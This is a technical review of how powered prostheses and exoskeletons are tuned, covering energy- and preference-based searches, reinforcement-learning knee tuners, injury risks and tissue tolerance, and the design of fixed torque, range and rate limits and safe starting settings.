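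### The ankle emulator: a warning

Welker and colleagues tested whether the evolutionary search that had worked for ankle exoskeletons would also work for prostheses. They used an emulator, a light artificial foot driven through cables by motors beside a treadmill, which software could make behave like many different devices. Five people with below-knee amputations took part, some more than once. In eight cases, the team searched for a setting that would minimize energy use, then compared the result with a generic setting and with the participant's own prosthesis. The last two columns of the table show the energy used with the optimized setting relative to each.

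| What the search tuned | Participant | Settings tried | Against generic setting | Against own prosthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heel stiffness and work | 1 | 24 | −3.5% | +11% |
| Simulated muscle and tendon | 2 | 28 | +1.4% | +13% |
| Sideways balance torque | 3 | 24 | −1.2% | +7% |
| Sideways balance torque | 4 | 24 | +9.1% | +9% |
| Ankle torque, five parameters | 1 | 48 | −3.0% | +16% |
| Ankle torque, four parameters | 1 | 32 | +5.2% | −5% |
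| Ankle torque, four parameters | 5 | 32 | +0.5% | +13% |
| Ankle torque, ten minutes per setting | 2 | 32 | +7.2% | +25% |

The measurement has an error of 2 to 3%, so the three small improvements over the generic setting mean little. By comparison, the same kind of search had reduced energy use by an average of 24% with an exoskeleton on one ankle. The five-parameter search reduced the added torque to almost nothing, which left the foot acting as a passive spring. To prevent this, the team fixed the peak torque at 0.5 N·m per kilogram, but the same participant then did worse than with the generic setting. A search for a personal limit should likewise allow very little assistance, in case that works best for the person.

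In a ninth case, the search optimized comfort instead of energy use. The first participant walked for 23 seconds at a time and said whether each setting was better or worse than the one before. Each round had five settings in 11 stretches of walking, enough to compare every pair once. The software turned his answers into scores and used them to guide the search. At the end, he could ask for three settings in any order. He ranked the search's starting setting first ("just right"), the generic one second ("too springy") and the optimized one last ("too passive").

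One person's search cannot show that preference tuning fails for prostheses in general. But this test was harder than Liu's, in which exoskeleton wearers compared their tuned profiles with random ones. The harder test is an obvious one to include when evaluating any tuning method.

Short exposures may partly explain this. Two participants also chose settings by talking to the experimenters as they walked, and later compared settings without knowing which was which. One said his own choice was comfortable at first but "didn't feel good later". The other said his had "definitely not enough push-off" and that the energy-optimized setting had the right amount. Both choices required more energy than any other setting compared.

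Welker and colleagues doubt that the controllers caused the energy results, because they tried several very different ones, two of which had reduced energy use in earlier prosthesis experiments. More time did not help in the ten-minute case either. They think the causes are more likely to lie with the users, because people with amputations can neither feel nor directly move the joint being tuned, may learn more slowly, and may care more about stability and comfort than about energy. A series of bad settings could also make learning harder by forcing a person to concentrate on not falling. The case series can't distinguish between these explanations, but the last would be a reason to keep bad settings rare even when none causes an injury.

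### Reinforcement learning on powered knees

Helen Huang, Jennie Si and their colleagues developed software that learns a rule for correcting whatever setting the user has now, rather than searching for one best setting. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions to take from the results of its own actions.

In Li and colleagues' version, the state x for each phase of the stride has two parts: how far the knee's peak angle is from a target, and how far the length of the phase is from a target. The targets come from average able-bodied walking. The action u is a change in stiffness, spring angle and damping. Every four strides the software makes a change and receives a cost,

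g = xᵀRₛx + uᵀRₐu,

where Rₛ and Rₐ are fixed weights. The cost grows with the square of the errors and of the changes, so the rule that minimizes it over time moves the knee toward the target without needlessly large adjustments.

The team tuned all 12 numbers with one non-disabled man and one man with an above-knee amputation. The software needed 28 to 43 changes to reach the target when it started from a rule trained on the same person's earlier walking, and 53 to 126 when it started from a random rule. The difference averaged 58 changes, or about seven minutes of walking.

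Before each trial, the experimenters checked that the person could walk on the starting setting without holding the handrail. If a peak angle then strayed more than 12 degrees from its target, the software went back to that setting. The trial then continued, and the software could repeat the same changes that had led to the reset. This happened with a second amputee, whose tuning began with a rule learned from a non-disabled man. In one phase of the stride, the cost climbed until the knee reached the 12-degree limit, dropped at the reset and climbed again. Three updates to the rule solved the problem, and the whole trial took 72 changes, or about nine minutes. To protect the user, a method would have to record which settings led to the limit and avoid them.

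In November 2026, Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues reported using the method on the Power Knee while users walked on a five-metre walkway, where they had to keep stopping and turning. They trained the rule on one non-disabled man, then used it to tune the knee's four clinical settings for three others, who wore the knee on an L-shaped adapter beside their own leg. No change could exceed 15% of a setting's range. All four trials reached the target, after 8 to 18 changes and 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking.

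One participant stumbled early in both of his trials. He did not fall, and the knee's movement recovered by the next change in settings, which the team took as a sign that the tuner was robust. But in a search for a safety limit, a stumble would count as evidence against the setting. Each trial started from a random setting, so the stumbles may reflect the starting point more than the learned rule. The choice of target can also create a hazard. With one target, the knee bent less in the air and the swing varied more, perhaps because the toe seemed closer to the ground.

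Le and colleagues worked with three people with above-knee amputations and a controller with 24 adjustable coefficients for the knee and ankle. They first let the software learn while participants walked with the prosthesis, changing the controller after every seven strides. The score, which measured how closely the joints matched able-bodied movement and torque, got steadily worse for two participants, while the third participant's score got worse and then partly recovered. The team stopped one session at the 35th of 50 rounds because the participant reported discomfort. The score did not include discomfort, so the software could not learn from it before the team stopped the session.

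Their alternative does the learning in simulation. The user walks for three minutes, and the simulator replays the recorded hip movement and ground forces while it varies the artificial knee and ankle. After 16 to 29 hours of computing, each participant tried 25 of the resulting controllers. The one that worked best on the real leg was always among the simulation's top five, and it improved the score by 42 to 59% over the standard controller. The 25 included some weak controllers, which the team chose on purpose to test the predictions. A clinic would try only the top three to five.

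This looks like the most promising way to reduce how often users are exposed to bad controllers, at least for level walking at one slow speed. It works only if people keep moving their hips in roughly the same way when the prosthesis changes, as the three participants did. The simulator also does not model pressure in the socket, so the top-ranked controller could still hurt the user.

All these methods also need somebody to choose the target. *Robotic Knee Tracking Control to Mimic the Intact Human Knee Profile* (2021) uses the movement of the person's other knee, which is more personal than an average but unavailable to someone who has lost both knees. Neither target indicates what the user will tolerate.

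### Hands and arms

An artificial hand does not carry the body's weight, so the usual harms are dropped or crushed objects and a sore limb in the socket. Many powered hands infer the user's intention from muscle signals measured through the skin. In *Shaping high-performance wearable robots for human motor and sensory reconstruction and enhancement*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that muscle fatigue makes these signals less accurate, and that skin moving against a wearable device can disrupt control so much that people stop using the device. A grip setting that works at a morning fitting may therefore fail by evening, so the user should test it at both times on something unbreakable.

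### What carries over from healthy exoskeleton wearers

The ways of asking users for feedback carry over fairly well to people with amputations, who can turn a dial, compare two settings or ask for more or less. Their choices of stiffness were repeatable. But nearly all of those studied were active walkers, and Shepherd and Rouse warn that less active people may be less sensitive to the device. Tuning rules learned on non-disabled people partly carry over, but the second amputee in Li's study shows why these rules need a bound and a reset.

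Numbers from devices strapped to healthy limbs should not be applied to prostheses. The force a healthy thigh tolerates under a strap is a poor predictor of what a residual limb tolerates in a socket, and energy use is a poor guide to choosing a setting that barely affects it. Adaptation times also differ. Shepherd and Rouse cite evidence that people take several weeks to adapt to a new prosthetic foot.

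A user who reports stiffness well may still report harm poorly. Three of the eight people in Shepherd and colleagues' experiment had lost a leg to vascular disease, and they tended to feel vibration less well than the others. Participants with weaker vibration sense were not generally worse at noticing changes in stiffness, though eight people are too few to rule out a link. But people can sense stiffness from the way the knee and hip move, which would not help them notice a sore forming in the socket.

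## What can injure a user and how much load the body tolerates

*Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* lists the nine risks of powered exoskeletons that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognizes. Falls, skin damage and changes in blood pressure can depend on the controller's settings, because a stronger or badly timed push puts more load on the body. Burns and early battery failure have little to do with those settings. The list has no separate entry for fractures that happen without a fall, although these were the most serious injuries in several trials.

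### Skin and the tissue beneath it

A cuff presses on the skin and drags along it. According to *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, pressure squeezes blood vessels and deforms tissue, most of all where bone lies close to the surface and at the edges of the cuff. Nam, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantification of Comfort for the Development of Binding Parts* that muscle tolerates less pressure than skin or fat, so damage may start in the muscle while the skin over it can still look normal.

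A cuff that drags on the skin applies a force called shear. Friction splits the outer layers of the skin, fluid fills the gap and a blister forms. Where the outer skin is thin, the cuff scrapes it off instead. Damp skin has more friction than dry or wet skin, so light sweating may do more harm than heavy sweating. A lining with more grip stops the cuff from slipping but passes the shear into deeper tissue. According to *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, repeated shear probably contributes more to soft tissue injury than pressure does. Prosthetic sockets apply both pressure and shear to the skin.

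### Joints and bones

The knee of an exoskeleton is usually a simple hinge, whereas a human knee rolls and slides as it bends. If the two don't turn about the same axis, the device and the leg follow slightly different paths, so the cuffs slide along the skin or the device pushes on the bones in unintended directions. Some misalignment is unavoidable, and a poor fit adds to it. Clinics often use one device for several patients a day, so a torque that was harmless in one session could cause injury in a later one if someone fastens the frame differently.

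A device can also drive a joint past its range. One hard push can tear a ligament, and repeated overstretching causes small injuries that add up. Limits based on a textbook range don't protect a person with a contracture, a permanent shortening of muscle or tendon that keeps the joint from moving through its normal range.

Fragile bone makes all of this more dangerous. Bass, Morin and colleagues, in *Incidental bilateral calcaneal fractures following overground walking with a wearable robotic exoskeleton*, describe a vicious cycle in which wheelchair users put less weight on their legs, lose bone and become more prone to fractures. Walking in an exoskeleton might reverse the loss, but *Overground robotic training effects on walking and secondary health conditions* found only one study of this, which reported no significant change in bone health.

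The fractures in published reports happened during ordinary use. Mahon and colleagues (2024) describe a 54-year-old man with a complete spinal cord injury at mid-back level who broke both shin bones. His first session ended after about 15 minutes because his knees had swollen severely. In *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, one participant broke both heel bones after two familiarization sessions and one training session. An experienced physiotherapist had screened this person and confirmed that they could stand for at least 30 minutes. The investigators suggest that fragile bone and the force at heel strike, which reaches about 36% of body weight in such devices, may have caused the fractures. Normal walking produces a peak force slightly above body weight, so a load most people would hardly notice may have been enough to break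 the bones.

Another fracture took much longer to appear. A person with an incomplete spinal cord injury trained for 18 half-hour sessions in the Lokomat, an exoskeleton mounted over a treadmill. At the start of the nineteenth, the person complained of knee pain, which was caused by a broken shin bone. A scan then showed low bone density, but not low enough to have ruled out the training. According to *Overground robotic training effects*, it is still hard to define a bone density below which people should not use exoskeletons.

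### Falls, exertion and blood pressure

People fall in exoskeletons when they lose their balance or when a motor or the power supply fails. A person with a walking impairment is less able to recover from a stumble, and the device adds weight to the legs. In one of the studies in *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury*, three participants fell into their overhead tether during six days of training. Two of them fell a total of three times because of programming errors in the exoskeleton, and the third fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches. The tether made these falls fairly harmless, but people who use an exoskeleton at home don't have one.

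The main signs of overexertion are tired arms, because many users support themselves on crutches, and muscle or back pain. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* reports that arm fatigue decreased with practice.

Some people with spinal cord injury become faint when they stand up because their blood pressure drops. Those with an injury in the upper back or neck are also at risk of autonomic dysreflexia, a sudden and dangerous rise in blood pressure. It starts with an irritation below the injury that the user may not feel, such as a tight strap or a full bladder. The irritation sets off a reflex that narrows the blood vessels, and the brain's signals to relax them cannot get past the injury.

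*Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2020) describes a Lokomat user who had four episodes of an atypical form of this condition. It appeared 20 minutes into the tenth session, after nine uneventful 40-minute sessions, so a safety check in the first session would have missed it. Hanging in the harness without stepping did not trigger it.

### How often people get hurt

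Bessler and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of stationary gait robots, which move a patient's legs over a treadmill or on footplates. Of the 985 people in those studies, between 79 and 124 (8 to 13%) had problems related to the device, with at least 169 problems in total. The counts are inexact because some studies used phrases such as "a few patients". At least 96 problems affected the skin or soft tissue, 40 affected muscles, joints or bones, and 21 were dizziness or changes in blood pressure. Only three were severe: a broken shin bone, an open skin wound and a tendon injury.

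The rate of reported problems depends heavily on what each team recorded. The review reports 259 problems per 100 users for the LokoHelp robot and 3 per 100 for the Gait Trainer. The LokoHelp is unlikely to have been more than 80 times as dangerous, because most of its problems were complaints about the harness, whereas the Gait Trainer studies recorded almost nothing except severe drops in blood pressure. The review also excluded studies that didn't mention adverse events. None of the 14 healthy people had a problem, but they trained for only one day each, so this is weak evidence about the risk to healthy users.

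Reporting is worse for wearable exoskeletons. Only 36 of the 87 studies in the systematic review of wearable devices gave any information about adverse effects, and 5 of the 15 articles in the review of gait speed did not mention whether any occurred. A study that doesn't mention adverse effects may have had none, or the researchers may not have asked about them.

Even in careful trials, the adverse event rate depends on which events are attributed to the device. *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability* reports 81 adverse events in 242 sessions with the ABLE exoskeleton, of which only eight were attributed to the device. That is about one event every three sessions if all events are counted, or one every 30 if only device-related events are. Comparison with another device makes these rates easier to interpret. In *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety,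 feasibility, and usability*, the ABLE had 17 adverse events in 100 sessions, compared with 31 in 100 sessions with unpowered leg braces, so the powered device may be the safer way to walk for some users.

*Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* (Spungen, Dematt and colleagues, 2024) provides the best data on how often fractures occur. The trial randomized 161 US veterans with spinal cord injury either to have an exoskeleton at home for four months or to continue with a wheelchair alone. The investigators recorded 11 fractures and attributed two, both in the heel, to the exoskeleton. These two happened without a fall, as the person began to stand and step, and X-rays suggested that the bones might already have been broken. After the investigators added foot X-rays to the screening, no further exoskeleton fractures occurred.

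Two fractures among 161 people is a rate of 1.2%, lower than the 3.4% that *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton* cites from an earlier review. But the investigators had screened 424 people and excluded 210, including 64 at least partly because of low bone density. The rate would probably have been higher without this screening. Nine other fractures resulted from wheelchair falls, transfers and other activities, but this does not show that the exoskeleton was safer than daily life, because people used it at home for an average of only 86 minutes a week.

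The FDA's database of device problems, MAUDE, contains more cases but does not record how many devices are in use. *Characterizing Complications of Deep Brain Stimulation Devices* explains that manufacturers and hospitals have to report certain problems, but many go unreported, and the FDA advises against using the database to calculate how common they are. It is more useful for identifying which kinds of injury are possible. *Risk management and regulations for lower limb medical exoskeletons* (He, Eguren and colleagues, 2017) searched it along with the published literature and, according to Bessler's summary, found malfunctions, skin damage and two fractures attributed to misalignment. The website Failure First describes a September 2024 report of a shin bone that broke while a ReWalk exoskeleton was raising its user from a chair. This account is second-hand, but it fits the pattern of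 fractures during normal operation.

These figures support only a rough ranking. Skin problems and pain are common and usually mild, while fractures are rare and affect mainly people with fragile bones. For tuning, the timing of problems matters more than this ranking. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, a 2026 review of 38 studies, reports that the mild problems occurred mostly when people first wore a device or after training became more intense. Both conditions apply when a therapist raises the torque for a new user.

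### How much pressure people tolerate

Researchers measure pressure tolerance by pressing a small probe into the skin or inflating a cuff around the limb, and they report it in kilopascals (kPa). For comparison, a normal upper blood pressure reading of 120 mmHg is 16 kPa. The table combines figures from *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* and, for the probe, *Real-Time Strap Pressure Sensor System for Powered Exoskeletons*.

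| Contact and people tested | Pain begins | Pain becomes unbearable |
|---|---|---|
| Small probe on the thigh | about 280–480 kPa | not given |
| Cuff around a limb, healthy people | 16–34 kPa | 42–91 kPa |
| Cuff around a limb, people with chronic pain | 10–18 kPa | below 25 kPa |

A cuff hurts at roughly a twentieth of the pressure at which a probe hurts, probably because the cuff squeezes much more tissue at once. Some people with chronic pain find a cuff unbearable at a pressure that a healthy person would not call painful.

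Nam and colleagues compared body parts by inflating a cuff around the legs of 20 healthy adults for two minutes at a time. At 40 kPa, the average pain rating was about 55 out of 100 at the thigh and 32 at the knee and lower leg. In Yandell and colleagues' pulling experiment, however, people tolerated the most force on the thigh, 867 N on average, compared with 702 N on the lower leg and 621 N on the shoulders. The thigh is therefore the leg site most sensitive to squeezing but least sensitive to pulling, so no single ranking of body parts applies to every strap.

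In Yandell's experiment, limits varied between people about as much on the shoulders and lower leg as on the thigh. Median limits ranged from 260 to 1,181 N on the shoulders and from 365 to 1,126 N on the lower leg. The true range is probably wider, because the ethics board capped the force at 1,200 N and seven of the ten participants reached that cap on the thigh in at least one trial. Not everyone became more tolerant with practice. Two people's shoulder limits fell over the four sessions, and three people had to stop the lower-leg tests after the second session because of temporary discomfort.

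Participants also tolerated more force when it rose faster, by 22% on the shoulders, 10% on the lower leg and 4% on the thigh. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the time a person takes to react. If they are right, a fast test overestimates the force a person is comfortable with, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

### How tolerance changes with time

A pressure that is comfortable at first may become painful. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* cites evidence that people start to feel pain within a few minutes at half the pressure that hurts immediately. Repeated squeezing at a low frequency, as in a walking exoskeleton, can also make pain accumulate. Pain and discomfort begin at lower pressures during walking than during standing, so a comfort test on a standing user would set the limit too high.

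In a second experiment by Nam and colleagues, 15 young men wore an inflated cuff on the thigh for five minutes at each of four pressures. Most thought they could bear 10 or 13.3 kPa for more than an hour. At 16.7 kPa, five said they could not and five were undecided. At 20 kPa, 12 said they could not. If the hypothetical hip exoskeleton user's thigh strap squeezed her leg at 16.7 kPa, her therapist would have almost no idea from these answers whether she could wear it for an hour. The men were also predicting, since nobody wore the cuff for that long.

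The experiment also measured oxygen in the thigh muscle. The average oxygen level was 12% above its starting value at 10 kPa, but 8% below it at 20 kPa. Individual responses varied widely. At 20 kPa, the level fell to about 85% of its starting value in nine men, while in two others it stayed above the starting value at every pressure. *Real-Time Strap Pressure Sensor System* puts the pressure at which oxygen supply begins to suffer much lower, at 40 mmHg, or about 5 kPa. The disagreement may come from measuring different tissue, and it is a good reason not to treat either number as a safety limit.

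Pain was only loosely related to the oxygen level, with a correlation of −0.47, so differences in one account for about 22% of the differences in the other. Even healthy people's answers about pain therefore leave out much of what is happening in the muscle.

Researchers used friction tests on human volunteers and pig skin to plot a curve of how much shear skin tolerates over time. The limit is about 40 to 45 kPa for three minutes of rubbing and 25 to 30 kPa for 23 minutes, where the curve ends. A technical report on testing personal care robots, ISO/TR 23482-1, has adopted the curve. But the original experiments rubbed the skin with a steel plate, and the check with a real cuff measured only the total force over the whole cuff. The curve also uses blistering as its end point, and a blister can lead to complications in someone with poor circulation, so a sensible limit for patients would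 be clearly lower. No comparable curve exists for the pressure of a cuff on a patient over several hours.

### Why limits for industrial robots do not carry over

ISO/TS 15066 gives pain-based limits for industrial robots that cover many parts of the body, but a load at those limits would be far too high for an hour of walking in an exoskeleton. An industrial robot touches a worker by accident and then moves away, whereas an exoskeleton presses on its user by design, about once a second. Researchers saw bruises, reddening and scraped skin after only two or three repeated measurements at the same spot.

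The shape of the contact matters as much as its duration. The industrial tests used small probes, and most people could not bear a cuff at the same pressure. The volunteers were also healthy adults. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* concludes that developers can borrow test methods from industry but not the limits. The limits may still be useful for accidental collisions between the robot and a therapist.

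### What sensors can detect

Sensors could cover some of what users fail to notice, but each kind measures only part of the load. A force sensor in a joint or strap measures the total force but misses a pressure peak over a bone. Thin pressure pads can detect the peak if they are placed over it, but their readings drift and change with temperature and curvature, and some pads leave marks on the skin. *Real-Time Strap Pressure Sensor System* recorded 1,000 mmHg, or 133 kPa, at two points on the thigh. These high readings are not directly comparable with the cuff thresholds, which describe pressure all the way around a limb.

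Posture also affects the readings. In *Force Sensing for Wearable Human-Robot Interfaces via Fluidic Innervation* (2026), a person wearing a pressure-sensing pad bent an elbow while holding up to 4.54 kg. The pressure rose reliably as the elbow bent, but the peak pressure did not rise steadily with the weight. Software that estimated load from the pad's pressure without accounting for the joint angle would get it wrong.

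*Comment on "Assessing Effectiveness and Costs in Robot-Mediated Lower Limbs Rehabilitation"* argues that poor alignment in the Lokomat does not threaten safety, because force sensors at the hip and knee stop the machine if the forces become unsafe. The sensors protect against large forces at the joints but are weaker protection against chafing under a cuff, and a force that is safe for most people may still break fragile bone. The case report on the Lokomat user's broken shin did not establish a cause, so it does not show whether poor alignment is dangerous.

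The table assumes a user with normal sensation, except in the rows on fragile bone and autonomic dysreflexia. For a user who cannot feel their legs, the second column would also be "no" for pressure, shear, misalignment and overstretching.

| Hazard | Can the user feel it in time? | Does it build up over exposures? | Can a sensor detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure under a cuff or in a socket | Often, but pain is a loose guide to oxygen supply | Yes, within minutes and over longer wear | Yes, with pads in the right places |
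| Shear and rubbing | Often as soreness, sometimes only after a blister forms | Yes; tolerance falls with time | Poorly; thin shear sensors are less reliable and alter the contact |
| Misalignment | Sometimes, as joint pain or a sliding cuff | Yes | Partly; joint sensors detect large forces but miss local peaks |
| Joint driven past its range | Usually if the stretch is slow, not if it is sudden | Yes, as small injuries add up | Yes, with angle sensors, if someone has measured the user's own range |
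| Fracture of fragile bone | Often not | Unclear; some happened in the first sessions, one after 18 | No; bone scans beforehand show only the risk |
| Fall | Usually only once it has begun | No, but fatigue makes it more likely | Yes, though perhaps too late to prevent it |
| Overexertion | Usually | Yes | Partly, from heart rate |
| Drop in blood pressure on standing | Usually, as dizziness | Not clearly | Yes, with a blood pressure monitor |
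| Autonomic dysreflexia | Not reliably | Unclear; it can first appear after many sessions | Yes, if someone monitors blood pressure during use |

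## Setting fixed outer limits and a safe starting point

An outer limit is a bound on torque, speed, range or rate of change that no tuning procedure can alter. It has to hold even when the learning software is badly wrong, a sensor has failed or the user feels nothing unusual. The designers and the clinician set these limits before the first trial. They also choose the safe seed, the setting from which tuning starts.

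### Limits the learning software cannot change

VariLeg is a leg exoskeleton for people with complete paralysis of the legs. One computer plans its steps, and three smaller ones drive the motors. *Development of VariLeg, an exoskeleton with variable stiffness actuation* (Schrade, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2018) explains that the team put the limits on joint angle, speed and torque in the motor-driving software so that they could rewrite the walking program without weakening the limits. Tuning software should run on the planning side for the same reason. The arm robot in *Design and Development of an Upper Limb Rehabilitative Robot with Dual Functionality* instead lets operators change its limits from the screen. This is convenient when fitting a new patient, but such a robot needs a lock that keeps the limits fixed during a session.

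Software limits can fail along with the software, so designers back them up with hardware. In *Identification of Hip and Knee Joint Impedance During the Swing Phase* (2021), the software slows the motor as the hip approaches 70° from neutral. Further checks at 75° and 77° switch the motor off, and the gap between slowing and shutoff keeps small overshoots from stopping it. The leg robot in *Cable-driven robotic interface for lower limb neuromechanics identification* (2019) has a light beam at the edge of the permitted range. If the leg swings too far, it blocks the beam and relays shut down the motor controller. Mechanical stops are the last defence, and VariLeg's team tested theirs at twice the motors' nominal torque.

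Torque also needs a cap. The hip exoskeleton in *Versatile Exoskeleton Control Supports Elderly Joint Energetics During Hip-Intensive Tasks* (2026) can produce 25 N·m, but the researchers capped it at 22 N·m for safety and to limit heat. The arm trainer in *Coordinative Motion-Based Bilateral Rehabilitation Training System with Exoskeleton and Haptic Devices* has a friction clutch that slips above a preset torque, regardless of what the motor does.

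A rate cap limits how abruptly the torque τ can change:

|τ(t) − τ(t − Δt)| ≤ r · Δt,

where Δt is the length of one control cycle and r is the highest permitted rate. If r is 80 N·m per second, a torque of 16 N·m takes at least 0.2 seconds to build up, about a fifth of a stride. The same cap slows the removal of torque, so an emergency stop may need a faster rate of its own.

A watchdog timer guards against the software freezing while the motor is still pushing. The control program has to reset the timer every cycle, and if it fails to do so in time, the timer triggers a stop. A short timeout limits how long a wrong torque can last but causes more false alarms, and the resulting unplanned stops carry their own risks. In *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications*, 60% of the 65 respondents named loss of communication as a cause of unintended shutdowns.

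### Stopping without causing a fall

People also need to be able to stop the device by hand. VariLeg has two shut-off buttons on its back, where staff can reach them, and the user can pause the movement with a button on the crutch. This is sensible because someone leaning on crutches can't safely let go to reach for a button.

Cutting the power can cause a fall. When staff switch off the motors of the VariLeg exoskeleton, it collapses, and they have to guide it and the user to the ground. They practised this several times with a non-disabled person wearing it before supervising paralysed users. Nobody fell in 95 training sessions with two users, but staff prevented three falls.

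A power failure can also leave a device rigid. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), researchers staged a fall during a power loss. The investigators recommended a fail-safe to keep the exoskeleton from freezing under load.

Exoskeletons that balance without crutches are harder to stop safely. *Bioinspired Postural Controllers for a Locked-Ankle Exoskeleton Targeting Complete SCI Users* points out that they have no stable position to stop in. It suggests duplicating critical parts so the device keeps working after a failure, or adding an airbag. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the same problem in humanoid robots, where a controlled stop depends on software that may itself have failed.

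The right response therefore depends on how much the user relies on the device. The hypothetical user can stand on her own legs, so her hip exoskeleton can reduce its torque to zero over a fraction of a second while a therapist walks beside her. An exoskeleton that carries a paralysed user should hold its position or lower the user slowly, which *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* calls a "graceful collapse". A harness or trained staff should be ready in case that fails.

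An exoskeleton could also help its user regain balance after a push. *ExoRecovery* (Orhan, Shafiee and colleagues, 2023) describes software that plans the recovery step. The planned steps were consistent with those people took when the motors gave no assistance, but this doesn't show that users would fall less often.

### Slowing down before the limit

A joint that reaches its limit at full speed has to stop very suddenly. A control barrier function is a formula that makes the device slow down earlier. The designer defines a quantity h that is positive inside the permitted region, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. In the simple form that *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (2026) uses, every command has to satisfy

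dh/dt + γh ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. Suppose that a hip must not bend beyond 40°, and let h be the number of degrees left. If γ is 5 per second, the hip may bend at up to 100° per second with 20° left, at 20° per second with 4° left, and not at all at the limit. The remaining distance can shrink no faster than e^(−γt), so it never falls below zero.

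A larger γ permits faster movement near the limit. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) describes this tuning as less restrictive but more short-sighted, since it leaves less time to brake. Motors also need time to change a joint's speed, so filters for joint angles often use an extended formula that accounts for acceleration.

In each control cycle, the filter checks the torque the controller requests. If that torque breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the closest torque that satisfies it. *Neurotremor* (2025) uses this method in a wearable arm device, together with caps on torque and its rate of change. The filter does not depend on how the controller works, so *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (2024) recommends it for learned controllers. The filter should be the last step before the motor, as in *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026), so that no later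 calculation can undo the correction. It also needs a margin for movement between sensor readings.

Gurriet, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Variable Assistance for Lower Body Exoskeletons*, tested a barrier filter on the Atalante exoskeleton with eight non-disabled people. The filter let the hip and knee of the swinging leg move freely within a band around the planned path and pushed back near the edges. The joints stayed within a band of 4° on either side of the path. But as the team widened the band to reduce assistance, the operator behind the exoskeleton had to help keep it stable. The filter limited joint angles, which can stay within bounds while a person loses their balance or a strap presses too hard on them.

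### From torque to pressure on the thigh

To choose a torque cap for the hypothetical user, her therapist has to estimate the pressure on her thigh. The centre of her thigh cuff is 0.25 m from the hip joint, and 80 cm² of the cuff presses on the leg. At 12 N·m, the force is

12 N·m ÷ 0.25 m = 48 N,

and the mean pressure is 48 N ÷ 0.008 m² = 6 kPa. The therapist is considering an outer limit of 16 N·m, slightly below the 18 N·m that the motor can deliver. This gives 64 N and 8 kPa. The force is less than a quarter of the 276 N at which the most sensitive participant in Yandell's pulling experiment typically stopped, but those were brief pulls on healthy people.

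The calculation assumes that the cuff pushes straight into the leg. *Design and Validation of a Robotic Knee Exoskeleton* (2026) describes an earlier prototype of its exoskeleton with cuffs only on the outer side of the leg. These cuffs transmitted torque through shear, and the device twisted around the leg at higher torques. The designers replaced them with cuffs that wrap around the front and back of the leg.

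The calculation also gives only the mean pressure, and the pressure at an edge is higher. A stiff cuff pushes in the flesh under it but not the flesh just outside, so the tissue at the rim bends sharply and pushes back harder. A slight tilt of the cuff adds to the load on one edge. Ghonasgi, Yousaf and colleagues (2021), in *A Modular Design for Distributed Measurement of Human–Robot Interaction Forces*, put 24 force sensors in an upper-arm cuff and found the highest load at an edge, near the strap. They tested only one person, but earlier studies had found the same pattern.

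Thin tissue over bone raises pressure too. *Changes in Tissue Composition and Load Response After Transtibial Amputation* measured skin pressure under an inflated leg cuff, which should spread load more evenly than a stiff cuff. At a cuff pressure of 8 kPa, average skin pressure ranged from about 9 kPa at the back of the calf to 11 kPa over the tendon below the kneecap.

The strap also presses on the leg before the motor applies any force. In *Sensing Pressure Distribution on a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton Physical Human-Machine Interface*, De Rossi, Vitiello and colleagues (2010) placed 12 cm² pressure pads under the thigh cuff of a gait robot and tested the setup on four healthy men. Fastening the strap put between 4 and 18 N on a pad, or about 3 to 15 kPa. When the robot pushed, the most heavily loaded pads carried up to 21% of the force.

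If the hypothetical user's cuff behaved the same way, each newton-metre of torque would add about 0.7 kPa at the most heavily loaded pad. At 16 N·m, the total pressure there would be about 14.5 kPa with a loose strap and 26 kPa with a tight one. Tightening the strap would therefore add as much pressure as about 17 N·m of torque.

No established safety factor covers all of this. Doubling the mean pressure is a reasonable first allowance. At the outer limit, this gives 16 kPa, the lowest pressure at which a cuff began to hurt healthy people in the tests described earlier. The allowance is enough for a loose strap but not for a tight one. The therapist can set the cap at 16 N·m if she checks the pressure at the cuff's edge with a pad and marks the strap so that staff fasten it equally tightly each time. If the pressure is above 16 kPa, she should loosen the strap, improve the padding or lower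 the cap.

### Choosing the safe seed

The safe seed of 6 N·m puts a force of only 24 N and a mean pressure of 3 kPa on the hypothetical user's thigh. She should still reach it gradually from zero, first standing and then walking slowly, and have her skin checked afterwards. The seed includes the timing of the torque as well as its size, since even 6 N·m could trip someone at the wrong moment.

Screening users comes before setting the limits and starting point. Schrade's team excluded people with restricted ankle, knee or hip movement and people who became dizzy during transfers or standing. The team also had a physical therapist measure each user's range of motion, and checked the device's fit before every session.

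They also started slowly, because their users might not notice a pressure point. Users sat in the exoskeleton for 20 minutes in the first session and stood for ten minutes in the second. Staff checked their skin after every session and taught them to have it checked at home. After any change to the hardware or software, a non-disabled person tried the device first. That can reveal a programming error, but it shows little about what a paralysed user's skin or bones will tolerate.

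Full assistance is sometimes safer than low assistance. Atalante, the exoskeleton Gurriet and colleagues tested, was less stable when it assisted less. They began each trial with 90 seconds of full assistance, then moved to the test level over 30 seconds. For an exoskeleton that carries its user, the safe starting point should be a well-tested gait with full support.

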